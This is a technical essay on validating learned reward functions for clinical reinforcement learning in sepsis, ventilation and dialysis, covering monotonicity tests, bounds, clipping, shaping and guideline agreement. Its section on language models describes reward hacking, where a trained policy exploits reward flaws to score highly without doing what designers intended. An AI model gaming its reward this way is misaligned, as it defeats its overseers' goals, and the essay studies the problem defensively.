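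The best policy under this reward gives everyone the low dose. If severity is the only confounder, 10 per cent of the mild and 50 per cent of the severe patients would die under this policy, or 30 per cent overall. Mortality under the clinicians' treatment was 25.25 per cent, and giving everyone the high dose would have lowered it to 22.5 per cent. So the policy trained on a reward that passed the check would cause 95 more deaths among these 2,000 patients than the clinicians' treatment did. The opposite reward, which favours high doses, would lead to the best of these policies, but it would fail the check because its correlation with survival is −0.26.

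Running the check separately within each severity group corrects both errors. The AUC of the dose-penalising reward falls to 0.47 among mild patients and 0.48 among severe ones. Both values are only slightly worse than chance, and the gap from 0.5 depends on the few patients who didn't get the usual dose for their group. Only five mild patients on the high dose died, and in each group the difference in mortality between doses is only about two standard errors. A real study would need many more patients who got the unusual dose for their group, and grouping can't correct for signs of severity that doctors noticed but nobody recorded.

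Tan and colleagues adjust for age, initial SOFA, other illnesses, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and ventilation when they evaluate policies, but not when they correlate reward with outcome. The same variables could define the groups for this check if they were recorded before the treatment under study. Timing matters especially for SOFA because its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. Grouping patients by a SOFA score taken during treatment would partly group them by the treatment itself.

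## Does the reward respond correctly to single measurements and doses?

The dose-penalising reward in the last example passed the outcome check because a total over a whole stay hides which inputs produced it. A researcher can examine those inputs directly by changing one of them and recomputing the reward. A reward has *input monotonicity* if it never moves the wrong way when one measurement improves and the others stay fixed. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a general definition for functions of many inputs. Let $x_\alpha$ be the measurements with a preferred direction, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher means better, and let $x_{\neg\alpha}$ be the rest. For every treatment $a$ and every value of $x_{\neg\alpha}$, the reward must satisfy

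$$r(x_\alpha,x_{\neg\alpha},a)\le r(x'_\alpha,x_{\neg\alpha},a)\quad\text{whenever } x_\alpha\le x'_\alpha$$

A reward can pass this check without satisfying outcome monotonicity. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere never changes in the wrong direction, but it ranks patients no better than chance.

A reward can also pass the outcome check but respond wrongly to a single measurement. Take $r=-0.1\times\text{SOFA}+0.05\times\text{lactate}$, and suppose that survivors average a SOFA score of 4 and a lactate of 1.5 mmol/l, while patients who die average 12 and 5. The mean reward per step is −0.33 for survivors and −0.95 for patients who die, so the reward would probably do well on the outcome check. But it increases with lactate, so if two treatments had the same effect on SOFA, the policy would choose the one that left lactate higher. Fitting can easily produce a wrong sign like this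 when two inputs rise and fall together, because the data determine their combined effect much better than their separate effects.

### Preferred directions and healthy ranges

For lactate and SOFA, lower is better. For pH, potassium and blood pressure, the healthy values are in the middle, and monotonicity is the wrong test. It would reject a reward that peaks at a sensible blood pressure and accept one that keeps rising up to 200 mmHg. The right test has two halves: the reward should rise with blood pressure below the healthy range and fall with it above. (Where that range lies is a matter for clinical guidelines.)

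The rewards that a language model wrote for medR use both shapes. Xu and colleagues first rescale each measurement to run from 0 to 1. A measurement with a healthy middle gets a bell curve, and one that should be low gets a decay:

$$S_{\text{bell}}(x)=e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2},\qquad S_{\text{low}}(x)=e^{-x/\tau}$$

A third form stays at 1 up to a threshold and decays beyond it. These scores are inputs to the potential. Xu and colleagues print the code for one example reward for each disease, and the scores below follow from the constants in that code.

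| Reward | Measurement | Shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Lactate | Decay above a threshold | 1 up to 1.6 mmol/l, 0.31 at 4 |
| Sepsis | Mean blood pressure | Bell | 1 at 75 mmHg, 0.64 at 58 and at 92 |
| Ventilation | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO₂) | Decay | 0.52 at 40 mmHg, 0.92 at 20 |
| Dialysis | Creatinine (rescaled) | Bell | 1 at 0.21, 0.09 at 0.10 |
| Dialysis | SOFA | Decay above a threshold | 1 at the minimum, 0.91 at the maximum |

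The two sepsis terms look reasonable, but the other three do not. A comment in the ventilation code gives the normal range of PaCO₂ as 35 to 45 mmHg and adds "lower better", and the score keeps rising even when the ventilator removes far too much carbon dioxide. The dialysis reward scores creatinine, a waste product that kidneys clear, on a bell curve centred on what the code takes to be the median of a cohort on dialysis. A comment gives the normal range as about 0.1 to 0.2 on the rescaled axis, but a patient at the lower end of that range scores almost nothing. Xu and colleagues had clinicians check which measurements the language model chose and why, but they don't mention a clinical check of the shapes of the reward terms.

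The SOFA term in the dialysis reward has the right direction and would pass any monotonicity test, but it is nearly flat. It is one of seven equally weighted terms, so going from the worst possible SOFA score to the best raises the potential by only 0.013, while one hour at the lowest dose level is penalized by 0.1.

### Counting violations

The test starts from recorded patient states that played no part in fitting the reward. For each directional measurement $i$, the researcher improves it by a clinically meaningful amount, such as 1 mmol/l of lactate, keeps the other inputs and the treatment fixed, and computes the change in reward $\Delta_i(s)$. The violation rate is the share of states in which the reward falls by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

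$$V_i=\frac1N\sum_{s}\mathbf 1\big(\Delta_i(s)<-\varepsilon\big)$$

The size of the violations matters as much as their rate. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 across recorded steps, wrong movements of 0.01 in 12 per cent of states hardly matter, but wrong movements of 0.4 in 2 per cent of states could matter a lot, especially if those are the patients in shock. The average size of the correct movements is also worth reporting, because it would reveal a term as flat as the SOFA score in the dialysis reward.

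Rewards built from a change in potential, such as medR's, need extra care. Lower lactate in the next state raises the reward, but lower lactate in the current state reduces it, because the patient now has less room to improve. A test that varies the current state would therefore report a violation almost everywhere in a sound reward. Varying both states together doesn't help. In the sepsis reward, discounting and the hourly decay multiply the next potential by 0.976, so a patient who stays healthy gets slightly less reward per hour than one who stays ill. The simplest solution is to test the potential itself. (Each of the three printed functions uses at least one name that the code never defines, so the researcher would have to repair them first.)

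Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will pass. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained networks on four standard datasets and looked for *counterexample pairs*: two inputs that differ in one feature, where the better value gets the worse output. For networks predicting the fuel economy of cars, up to 50 per cent of the data points belonged to such a pair, and across all four datasets the figure reached 98 per cent. This count is stricter than $V_i$ because the search covers the feature's whole range instead of one change. In the heart disease dataset, predicted risk was required to rise with resting blood pressure. In intensive care, blood pressure is healthiest in a middle range, so the required directions have to be chosen again for each use.

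Changing one measurement at a time can also miss violations. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending, in which four of the 13 features should be monotonic. For one person in the data, the output moved in the right direction when any one of the four features changed alone, but in the wrong direction when several changed together. Suppose, for example, that a patient's reward is 0, that improving either lactate or SOFA alone raises it to 0.2, and that improving both lowers it to −0.1. Each change passes when tested alone, but improving SOFA after lactate has already improved lowers the reward from 0.2 to −0.1. A better test improves several measurements one after another, in random order, and checks the reward after each change.

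### Patients who cannot exist

Like SOFA, shock index and the ratio of arterial oxygen to inspired oxygen are CN-PR inputs that depend on other inputs, since the state also includes their components. If a patient has a heart rate of 110 and a systolic pressure of 90, her shock index is 110/90, or 1.22. A test that raises the pressure to 110 should also lower the index to 1.0, because we learn little about real patients if it stays at 1.22.

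Recalculating these variables after each change solves part of the problem, but physiology also links measurements that no formula connects. Lowering PaCO₂ from 40 to 25 mmHg, with everything else fixed, raises the ventilation reward by 0.28. In a real patient, pH would also rise, by about 0.08 for each 10 mmHg if PaCO₂ fell quickly. A patient who started at pH 7.40 would end at 7.52 and lose 0.94 on the equally weighted pH term, so the total would fall. A patient who started at 7.28 would end at 7.40 and gain on both terms. The one-variable test finds a real fault in the formula but doesn't show which patients it would affect.

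One can restrict the test to combinations of values that occur in the records. One way is to discard any altered state that is further from its nearest recorded neighbour than, say, 95 per cent of recorded states are from theirs. This removes the unusual patients for whom a fitted reward is most likely to be wrong, so I would report the violation rate with and without the restriction. Another way is to compare pairs of recorded patients who differ in lactate but are close on everything else. With 48 variables, however, few pairs are close, and the remaining differences could account for the change in reward.

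### Building monotonicity in, or proving it

A network is monotonic by construction if every weight on the paths from a directional input to the output is non-negative and each unit's output never falls as its input rises. This guarantee holds for every possible input, but it severely restricts the reward. Most such networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, so each further improvement must raise the reward by at least as much as the one before. A fall in lactate from 2 to 1 mmol/l would have to raise the reward at least as much as a fall from 6 to 5, although the fall from 6 to 5 matters more clinically. Such a network could not reproduce medR's lactate score, which stops rising once lactate is normal.

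Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary ReLU network and then prove that it is monotonic. With one hidden layer, the network and its slope along input $\ell$ are

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\max(0,\,w_i^\top x+b_i),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}=\sum_i z_i\,a_i\,w_{i,\ell}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. The slope depends only on which units are active, so one can search for its lowest value over a whole box of possible inputs. This is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, an optimisation with linear constraints and some on-off variables, and standard solvers handle it. If the lowest slope is not negative, the network is monotonic everywhere in the box.

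The proof also covers inputs that no recorded patient has, so it can find violations that a count over recorded patients misses. Let $f=\max(0,x)-1.5\max(0,x+y-1)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The slope along $x$ is 1 when $x+y$ is below 1 and −0.5 when it is above. If $x+y$ stays below 1 for all recorded patients before and after the change, the violation rate is zero, but the solver still finds the slope of −0.5. The inputs where it finds this slope may be a combination that no patient could have. Linear relations, such as mean pressure lying between diastolic and systolic, can be added to the programme as constraints to rule out some of these combinations. Ratios such as shock index are harder to add.

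The computation needed for the search limits how large the network can be. Liu and colleagues call an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables, though a solver that stops early can still supply a proof if its lower bound on the slope is non-negative. They split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and certify each one, which can fail even when the whole network is monotonic. During training they penalise negative slopes, increasing the penalty until the network passes. CN-PR's reward network, with a hidden size of 128, looks small enough to certify. The clipping and squashing that follow can flatten a response but not reverse it. The researcher would need one proof per measurement for each of the 25 treatments. Tan and colleagues report no such test.

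Sivaraman and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. For a given patient, a solver searches all versions of that patient with equal or worse directional measurements, and the corrected output is the highest value the network gives any of them. They prove that this corrected function, called an envelope, is monotonic whatever the original network was. The correction reduced accuracy little, and on the heart disease data accuracy stayed at 0.85. The search adds a few seconds per prediction, whereas searching the whole input space for a counterexample pair takes 48 minutes. At two seconds each, correcting the rewards for the CN-PR cohort (at most 25,370 stays of 18 steps) would take up to about ten and a half days on one machine. They also feed counterexamples back into training, which encourages monotonicity but does not guarantee it.

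*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents LipVor, a method for networks with smooth units. If the slope at a point is a positive number $g$ and cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance of $g/L$ from that point. LipVor checks whether balls of this radius around finitely many points cover the whole input space, which would show that the slope is positive everywhere. This works best with few inputs. If the slope is 0.5 at every point checked and $L=2$, each radius is 0.25, and a regular grid would need $14^{48}$ points, or about $10^{55}$, to cover 48 inputs between 0 and 1.

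All these guarantees depend on the directions the researcher declares. For example, the medR ventilation reward would receive a perfect certificate if the researcher declared that lower PaCO₂ is better.

### What CN-PR's dose surfaces show

Doses need a different test from measurements because more treatment is neither good nor bad in itself. Tan and colleagues computed the CN-PR reward for every combination of fluid and vasopressor level in three groups of patients, with SOFA scores below 5, from 5 to 15, and above 15. In the mildest group, the reward fell as either dose rose. In the most severe group, moderate treatment earned more than minimal treatment. Tan and colleagues consider this pattern clinically plausible.

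It is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if neither treatment had any effect, because the confounding in the earlier mortality example can also occur within each severity group. When a doctor gives high doses to a patient with a SOFA score of 3, she has often seen something that the score does not capture, and such patients die more often than others with the same score. Some patients with a SOFA score above 15 receive little treatment because their doctors and families have decided to stop. Nearly all of them die, which makes minimal treatment look harmful. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may have residual confounding.

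The surfaces probably don't just reflect how often clinicians use each dose. Clinicians mostly gave low doses at every severity, while the reward favours moderate doses for the sickest patients. This comparison is loose, because Tan and colleagues divide patients at a SOFA score of 8 when they count doses. The preference loss also doesn't favour common treatments, unlike inverse reinforcement learning. Prescribing habits can still affect the reward, because clinicians choose which patients get which dose.

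Some parts of the surfaces must rest on very few patients. On the standard SOFA scale, norepinephrine above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute gives 4 points by itself, and CN-PR's top vasopressor level starts at about 0.17. If the score covers the same hours as the dose, a patient in the mildest group can receive that much only if every other organ scores zero. Printing the number of recorded steps in each cell would show where the network is extrapolating. Extrapolated rewards do no direct harm while an offline algorithm uses the reward only for recorded steps, as CN-PR's does, but they become dangerous if someone uses the reward to score the policy's own recommendations or to train a policy in a simulator.

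A negative control could help separate treatment effects from doctors' suspicions. One could refit the reward with a harmless action added to the inputs, such as the number of blood tests in the next four hours. Blood tests hardly affect survival over that time, but doctors order more of them when they are worried about a patient. If the refitted reward penalised blood tests in patients with low SOFA scores, there would be little reason to trust its penalty on vasopressors.

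### Saliency maps and edited inputs

Researchers outside medicine had tried similar probes on learned rewards earlier. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They used *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the reward reacts to a small change in each input, to guess what a network had learned. They then tested the guess with inputs they had edited by hand.

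In one experiment, an agent moved through a small grid towards a goal block and received a reward of 1 when it covered the block. The learned reward matched the true one on ordinary data. However, a saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the true rule also needs the picture before the move to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible. Its output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal from the picture, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two.

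Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. A reward can therefore fail an input test and still produce a good policy, and potential-based shaping guarantees that such cases exist. If the mortality-only reward is shaped with a potential of 0.05 times lactate, set to zero at the end of the stay, the reward at every step before the last increases with lactate in the next state, but the best policy doesn't change. The grid reward was still wrong, and Michaud and colleagues note that it would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goals.

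They also trained rewards on Atari video games. In Seaquest, the network responded most strongly to the score display, which changes when a point is won. In hospital records, the time of a measurement can be a similar giveaway. In medR's sepsis reward, a third of the potential depends on how recent the six chosen measurements are. Take a patient at the start of a stay with a lactate of 4 mmol/l, measured six hours ago, whose other five measurements are fresh and have the same health score. A new test that again shows 4 raises the potential by 0.035. A real fall to 1.6 mmol/l, with all measurements fresh, raises it by 0.038. Xu and colleagues intended to discount stale data, but a treatment can earn reward because clinicians usually order a blood test after giving it. A researcher can detect this by changing only the measurement times.

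## Bounds on the reward and on the return

A reward is *bounded* if it stays within a known finite range for every possible input. Tests on single inputs don't check this, because they show only the direction in which the reward moves. Without a bound, a few extreme outputs can dominate training. Suppose 999 recorded steps have rewards between −1 and 1, and a mistyped laboratory value gives one more step a reward of 200. If a value network trained to reduce squared error starts by predicting 0 everywhere, the mistyped step contributes 40,000 to the total error and all the others together at most 999, so training mostly fits the network to one wrong number. The error also spreads to earlier steps, because each value estimate includes the discounted value of the next state, and the policy then favours whatever treatment came before the mistake.

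### A range seen in the data

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built their reward from a fitted mortality model. A small network predicts the probability $f(o)$ that a patient with current measurements $o$ will die. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death over the next four hours:

$$r=\ell(o)-\ell(o'),\qquad \ell(o)=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}$$

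The printed formula multiplies the second term by an extra $f(o')$, which the description in words does not mention. The reward uses log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Across more than 186,000 recorded steps, the rewards lay between −3 and 3.

The formula does not enforce that range, because log-odds have no limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A fall in predicted risk from 60 to 40 per cent gives a reward of 0.81. A fall from 1 to 0.01 per cent gives 4.6, although it would save at most one patient in a hundred, compared with twenty for the first fall. A policy could therefore earn more reward by moving low-risk patients towards measurements where the network is overconfident than by helping the sickest patients.

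A researcher can calculate a range for the log-odds that holds for every input. Peng and colleagues rescale each input to lie between 0 and 1, so the largest sum that can enter a unit in the first layer is its bias plus all its positive weights, and the smallest is its bias plus all its negative weights. Carrying these limits through the remaining layers gives the range. It is usually wider than necessary, but for ReLU networks the solvers used for monotonicity proofs can find the exact range. The guarantee fails if a new patient's lactate is above the highest value in the training data, unless the software first caps the rescaled value at 1. A simpler method is to restrict the predicted risk to between 1 and 99 per cent, which keeps the log-odds within ±4.6 and the reward within ±9.2.

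### From reward to return

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, no return over $T$ steps can exceed the sum of the discounted maxima:

$$|G(\tau)|\le\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tR_{\max}=R_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 18 four-hour steps, the return can't exceed 16.55 in absolute value. This limit falls to 5.85 with six steps left and to 1 at the last step. A value estimate of 20 is therefore wrong at any step, and an estimate of 3 is wrong at the last step.

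The size of the error can suggest its cause. If the code doesn't mark the last step as the end, it adds the value of a nonexistent next state, and estimates can approach the limit for an endless stay, $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Smaller excesses are more likely to come from overestimating the values of some treatments. Estimates below −16.55 are less worrying in CN-PR, because its training algorithm is designed to lower the values of rare treatments. This check can't rule out errors, because an estimate within the limits can still be badly wrong.

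A bound on the reward is easy to mistake for a bound on the return. To stabilise training, Peng and colleagues penalised value estimates above 3, the largest reward they had observed for a single step. But a value estimate is a sum of rewards and can legitimately be larger. They reported values between 3.73 and 5.72 for every policy, including 3.76 for the clinicians. The penalty as printed, $\lambda\max(|Q-3|,0)$, also penalises estimates below 3, because an absolute value is never negative. If the code matches the formula, training pulls value estimates for dying patients up towards 3.

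For a reward that is a difference, there is a much tighter limit. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-odds at step $t$. Then

$$G(\tau)=\ell_0-\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\ell_t+\gamma^{T-1}\ell_T\Big]$$

The weights in the bracket add up to 1, so the return is the initial log-odds minus a weighted average of the later ones. If the risks are between 1 and 99 per cent, the return cannot exceed 9.2 for a stay of any length, whereas the general formula gives an upper bound of 152 over 18 steps.

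The reported return of 5.72 means that the odds of death fall about 300-fold, and the clinicians' return of 3.76 means that they fall 43-fold. A 43-fold fall seems too large for an average over a cohort in which 12 per cent died, especially as the mortality model classified only 73.1 per cent of test cases correctly.

A reported return can also be used to check the range of the reward. Xu and colleagues scored policies with a separate reward written by DeepSeek-R1, and the clinicians' sepsis treatment scored −54.50. With 72 hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards between −1 and 1 cannot be less than −51.5. Either some of the rewards were below −1 or the scores were not discounted. Xu and colleagues don't give the range, so a ten-point difference in score is hard to interpret.

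### Clipping and tanh in CN-PR

CN-PR has a guaranteed bound. Tan and colleagues clip the rewards at the 1st and 99th percentiles and then apply $\tanh(r/c)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. They state that this preserves relative ordering. That is true of single rewards, apart from ties at the two ends, but not of sums. With $c=1$:

| Trajectory | Raw rewards | Raw total | Total after tanh |
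|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.52 |

The order reverses for any $c$ below about 2.1. For large $c$, tanh is almost linear over the range of the rewards and the problem disappears, so the missing value of $c$ matters. The preference loss compares totals of the raw rewards, whereas the policy maximises the total of the squashed rewards. The fitted reward can therefore rank a pair of patients correctly, and squashing can then reverse their order before policy training begins. Counting the held-out pairs that change order would be easy.

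The same thing happens with harm. One step at −6 has a lower raw total than three steps at −1, but after tanh the totals are −1.00 and −2.28, so the policy would choose the one very harmful step over the three mildly harmful ones. Tanh also shrinks the differences between large negative rewards. Raw rewards of −3 and −4 become −0.995 and −0.999, so the reward may hardly distinguish between treatments for the sickest patients.

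Clipping can make a policy prefer a treatment with rare but catastrophic outcomes. Suppose that treatment A always earns 0.2, while treatment B earns 0.3 in 99.5 per cent of cases and −40 in the other 0.5 per cent, when it stops the patient's heart. The expected rewards are 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. If rewards are clipped at a 1st percentile of −2, B's expected reward rises to 0.29 and the policy prefers B.

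The CN-PR cohort has 25,370 stays of at most 18 steps each, or at most 456,660 steps in total. The lowest 1 per cent of rewards therefore covers at most about 4,600 steps, little more than one for each of the 3,877 deaths. If the network gives its lowest rewards just before death, clipping gives those steps the same reward as a step that is merely bad.

Clipping is still useful when the extreme rewards are errors. A researcher can check whether they are by looking up the patients whose steps were clipped. If many died within a day, the low rewards carried real information, and it would be better to choose the lower bound on clinical grounds, for example by reserving −1 for death and keeping all other rewards between −0.1 and 0.1.

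### Evidence from language models

The best recent evidence on bounded rewards comes from training chatbots. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward fitted to people's preferences.) They recommend a reward that is bounded and that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the reward $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid:

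$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer beats the reference.

In one experiment, they trained the small model Gemma2-2B with different ceilings on the reward. With lower ceilings, the model earned less reward but gave better answers, as judged by another language model. They then compared several ways of limiting or rescaling the reward. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model to the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for answer length.

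| Reward used in training | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to the mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping did not help, and the clipped version's answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. One likely reason is that the bound was not fixed, which it must be to limit exploitation. It was calculated from a running mean and standard deviation, so it rose with the mean as the policy found answers with higher rewards.

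Fu and colleagues also prove that if every reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 10,000, which is not very informative for an 18-step stay, because the return cannot exceed 16.55 in absolute value and its variance is therefore already below 274. The theorem also requires the whole reward to be bounded, but their training penalizes the model at each word fragment for drifting from the starting model, and the sigmoid does not limit that penalty.

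These results transfer only partly to hospital records. A chatbot in training is rewarded for new answers it produces, so it can find answers that the reward model overrates. An offline policy receives rewards only for recorded steps, and its errors come mainly from extrapolated values. A fixed bound limits how large such values can legitimately be, but it doesn't make the reward correct.

### Constants and length of stay

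PAR is always positive, so giving it at every step of a hospital stay would also favor longer stays. A patient who did exactly as well as the reference would receive 0.5 per step, which adds up to 9 over 18 steps but 3 over 6. Chatbot training avoids this by giving the reward once, at the end of the answer.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes returns by different amounts when stays differ in length. If one treatment gets a patient home after 6 steps and another after 18, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds 0.6 to the first return and 1.8 to the second, before discounting. This favours the slower treatment by 1.2. A negative constant favours shorter stays, including those cut short by death.

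Potential-based shaping shows that the final step is missing a correction. With $\gamma=0.99$, a potential of −10 in every state adds $0.99\times(-10)+10=0.1$ to the reward at each step. But the potential must be zero at the end, so the final step should add 10 instead of 0.1. The discounted total is then exactly 10 for a stay of any length, which removes the preference for long stays.

Fitting a reward to preferences does not reliably determine the constant added to every reward. If two trajectories have the same number of steps, the constant cancels out of the comparison. If they don't, the fit can use the constant to predict the outcome of the comparison from the trajectories' lengths. CN-PR's penalty on squared rewards keeps the constant small but does not remove it. To measure the constant's effect, a researcher could add 0.1 to every reward, retrain the policy, and count how many recommendations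 change.

With log-odds rewards, it matters whether the return sums the level at each step or the change between steps. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, also used the log-odds of death for sepsis, but they summed the level as a cost. A patient with a constant risk of 10 per cent has log-odds of −2.2. Since a lower cost is better, she gains 2.2 with every further step in intensive care, even though her condition never improves. Above 50 per cent risk, the log-odds are positive, so each extra step adds to the cost.

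The zero point at 50 per cent is also arbitrary. Peng and colleagues trained their mortality model on equal numbers of survivors and patients who died, which raises the predicted log-odds by about 2 compared with a model that reflects the true death rate. Their reward is a difference, so most of this shift cancels. If the rewards were levels instead, the shift would add about 36 to their sum over 18 steps and 12 over 6. The shift would not affect the planner that Parbhoo and colleagues used, because it compares plans that all run for five steps, but their formula for evaluating policies totals the rewards over recorded histories of different lengths.

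Their reward for HIV treatment is unbounded, because it includes the logarithm of the CD4 immune cell count, which falls without limit as the count approaches zero. The reward also deliberately adds a bonus of 5 at each visit where the virus is undetectable. This is reasonable because HIV patients stay in treatment for life and the aim is to keep the virus suppressed. In intensive care, by contrast, the aim is for the patient to recover and leave.

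### Does medR remove the incentive to wait?

Xu and colleagues make this argument against reward functions that combine a final reward for survival with bonuses for stable measurements. A policy can, they say, collect the bonuses by keeping a patient safe without moving her towards discharge. As evidence, they report that such functions do badly on their competence measure and that the resulting policies score low under the DeepSeek-R1 reward. In sepsis, the combined reward scored −17.73 and medR −12.37. In dialysis, the scores were −35.57 and −34.73, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals, and a version of medR written by a smaller language model scored −39.49.

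None of these numbers measures whether the reward favors a longer stay over recovery. A direct test is to invent two trajectories and check whether a patient who stays stable but ill for 18 steps gets a higher return than one who recovers and goes home after 6.

medR's remedy is a shrinking potential, which removes the bonus because a patient who stays stable loses a little potential every hour. But medR does not satisfy the conditions of the shaping theorem, which guarantees that shaping doesn't change the best policy for an underlying reward. Xu and colleagues deliberately dropped that reward, survival. If they set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, the potential terms would add up to the same amount for every treatment. Only the dose penalties would then differ, so the best policy would be never to treat anyone.

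So medR depends on the leftover final potential. The decay discourages waiting, but it can also favour an early death over a slow recovery. For example, if a patient dies at hour 24 with a health score of zero, just after a full set of measurements, the fresh measurements alone add 0.19 to her return (leaving out a competence term that the code never defines). A complete recovery at hour 72 can add only 0.17.

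A safer design would keep a final reward for survival, add the change in potential at each step, and set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. The potential then adds no reward for prolonging the episode, and the return still depends on survival.

### How much the final outcome counts

Xu and colleagues also complain that published designs often give the final outcome so much weight that the intermediate rewards have little influence. Judging this requires comparing total rewards over a stay rather than individual rewards.

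| Reward | Paid at the end | Paid along the way | Possible total along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality only, as used by Xu and colleagues | +100 or −100 | Nothing | 0 |
| Language model as scorer, also theirs | No separate payment | Credit for steps the model considers crucial | Forced to +15 or −15 |
| NEWS2 | 0 or −1 | 0 to −1 per step | Down to −15.7 over 17 steps |
| CN-PR | No separate payment | −1 to 1 per step | ±16.55 over 18 steps |
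| medR, sepsis example | At most 0.17 at hour 72 | Dose cost of up to 0.5 per hour | Down to about −26 over 72 hours |

In the NEWS2 reward, the steps can easily outweigh death, while in the mortality-only reward nothing else counts. Between these extremes, one can calculate how large the final reward must be for survival always to win. Suppose that survivors receive $+R$ at the last step, patients who die receive $-R$, and every step also pays between −1 and 1. Among stays of 18 steps, the worst survivor outscores the best patient who dies only if

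$$R>\frac{16.55}{0.99^{17}}\approx 19.6$$

A final reward of 15 would not be enough, and 100 would be far more than necessary. A smaller $R$ may be justified if the intermediate rewards rarely approach their limits, but the researcher should check this on recorded stays.

Discounting can also shrink a large final reward to almost nothing. Xu and colleagues use hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99 for dialysis, with stays of up to 60 days. A final reward of 100 is worth 9 at the start of a 10-day stay and about 0.00005 at the start of a 60-day stay. If a reward combines ±100 for the outcome with hourly feedback on kidney function, the return from the start of a stay therefore depends mostly on the outcome when the stay is short and on kidney function when it is long.

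The scale of the reward also matters, even though multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. Tan and colleagues train every policy with the same settings, including the strength of the penalty that keeps value estimates low for rare treatments. Multiplying a reward by 100 would increase the squared errors in training 10,000-fold but that penalty only about 100-fold. The penalty would then lose most of its influence, and the policy could move further from what clinicians do. Comparing two rewards fairly therefore requires putting them on a similar scale or tuning the penalty separately for each.

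## Agreement with clinical guidelines

A reward can stay within its bounds and still favour treatments that doctors have good reason to avoid. Clinical guidelines are an outside standard for detecting this because they compare treatments explicitly and grade the evidence for each comparison. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) contain 129 statements from a panel of 69 people in 23 countries. The panel uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones, and separately rates the certainty of the evidence from very low to high. For example, it strongly recommends immediate antibiotics in probable septic shock, although the certainty of the evidence is very low.

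### Turning recommendations into test pairs

To turn a recommendation into a test, a researcher describes a patient to whom it applies and two options, one of which the panel prefers. The reward should be higher for the preferred option. One invented patient proves little, so the researcher repeats the comparison for every recorded patient who fits the description. If $x_i^+$ is the preferred option for patient $i$ and $x_i^-$ the alternative, the agreement rate for recommendation $k$ is

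$$A_k=\frac1{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\mathbf 1\big(r(x_i^+)-r(x_i^-)>\delta\big)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of such patients and $\delta$ is a small tolerance, such as a tenth of the reward's standard deviation across recorded steps. When either option is acceptable, the right answer is indifference, and the researcher counts the patients for whom the two rewards differ by at most $\delta$. A reward that is zero everywhere gets all the indifference pairs right and all the preference pairs wrong, so the two kinds need separate totals.

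The test set below has ten preferences and three indifferences. The thresholds come from the SCCM guideline, which also covers ventilation in sepsis. The alternatives are examples of what its panel advises against. ARDS (acute respiratory distress syndrome) is a severe inflammation of the lungs. Plateau pressure is the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in, and PEEP is the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of a breath out.

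| Patient | Preferred | Alternative | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, under 65 | Mean pressure target of 65 mmHg | 85 mmHg | Strong | Moderate |
| Septic shock, 65 or older | Target of 60–65 mmHg | 75–80 mmHg | Weak | Low |
| Septic shock, first 3 hours | At least 30 ml/kg of crystalloid (a salt solution) | 10 ml/kg | Weak | Low |
| Septic shock, first vasopressor | Norepinephrine | Dopamine | Strong | High |
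| Sepsis, needs fluid | Crystalloid | Starch solution | Strong | High |
| Septic shock, norepinephrine dose rising | Add vasopressin | Norepinephrine alone | Weak | Moderate |
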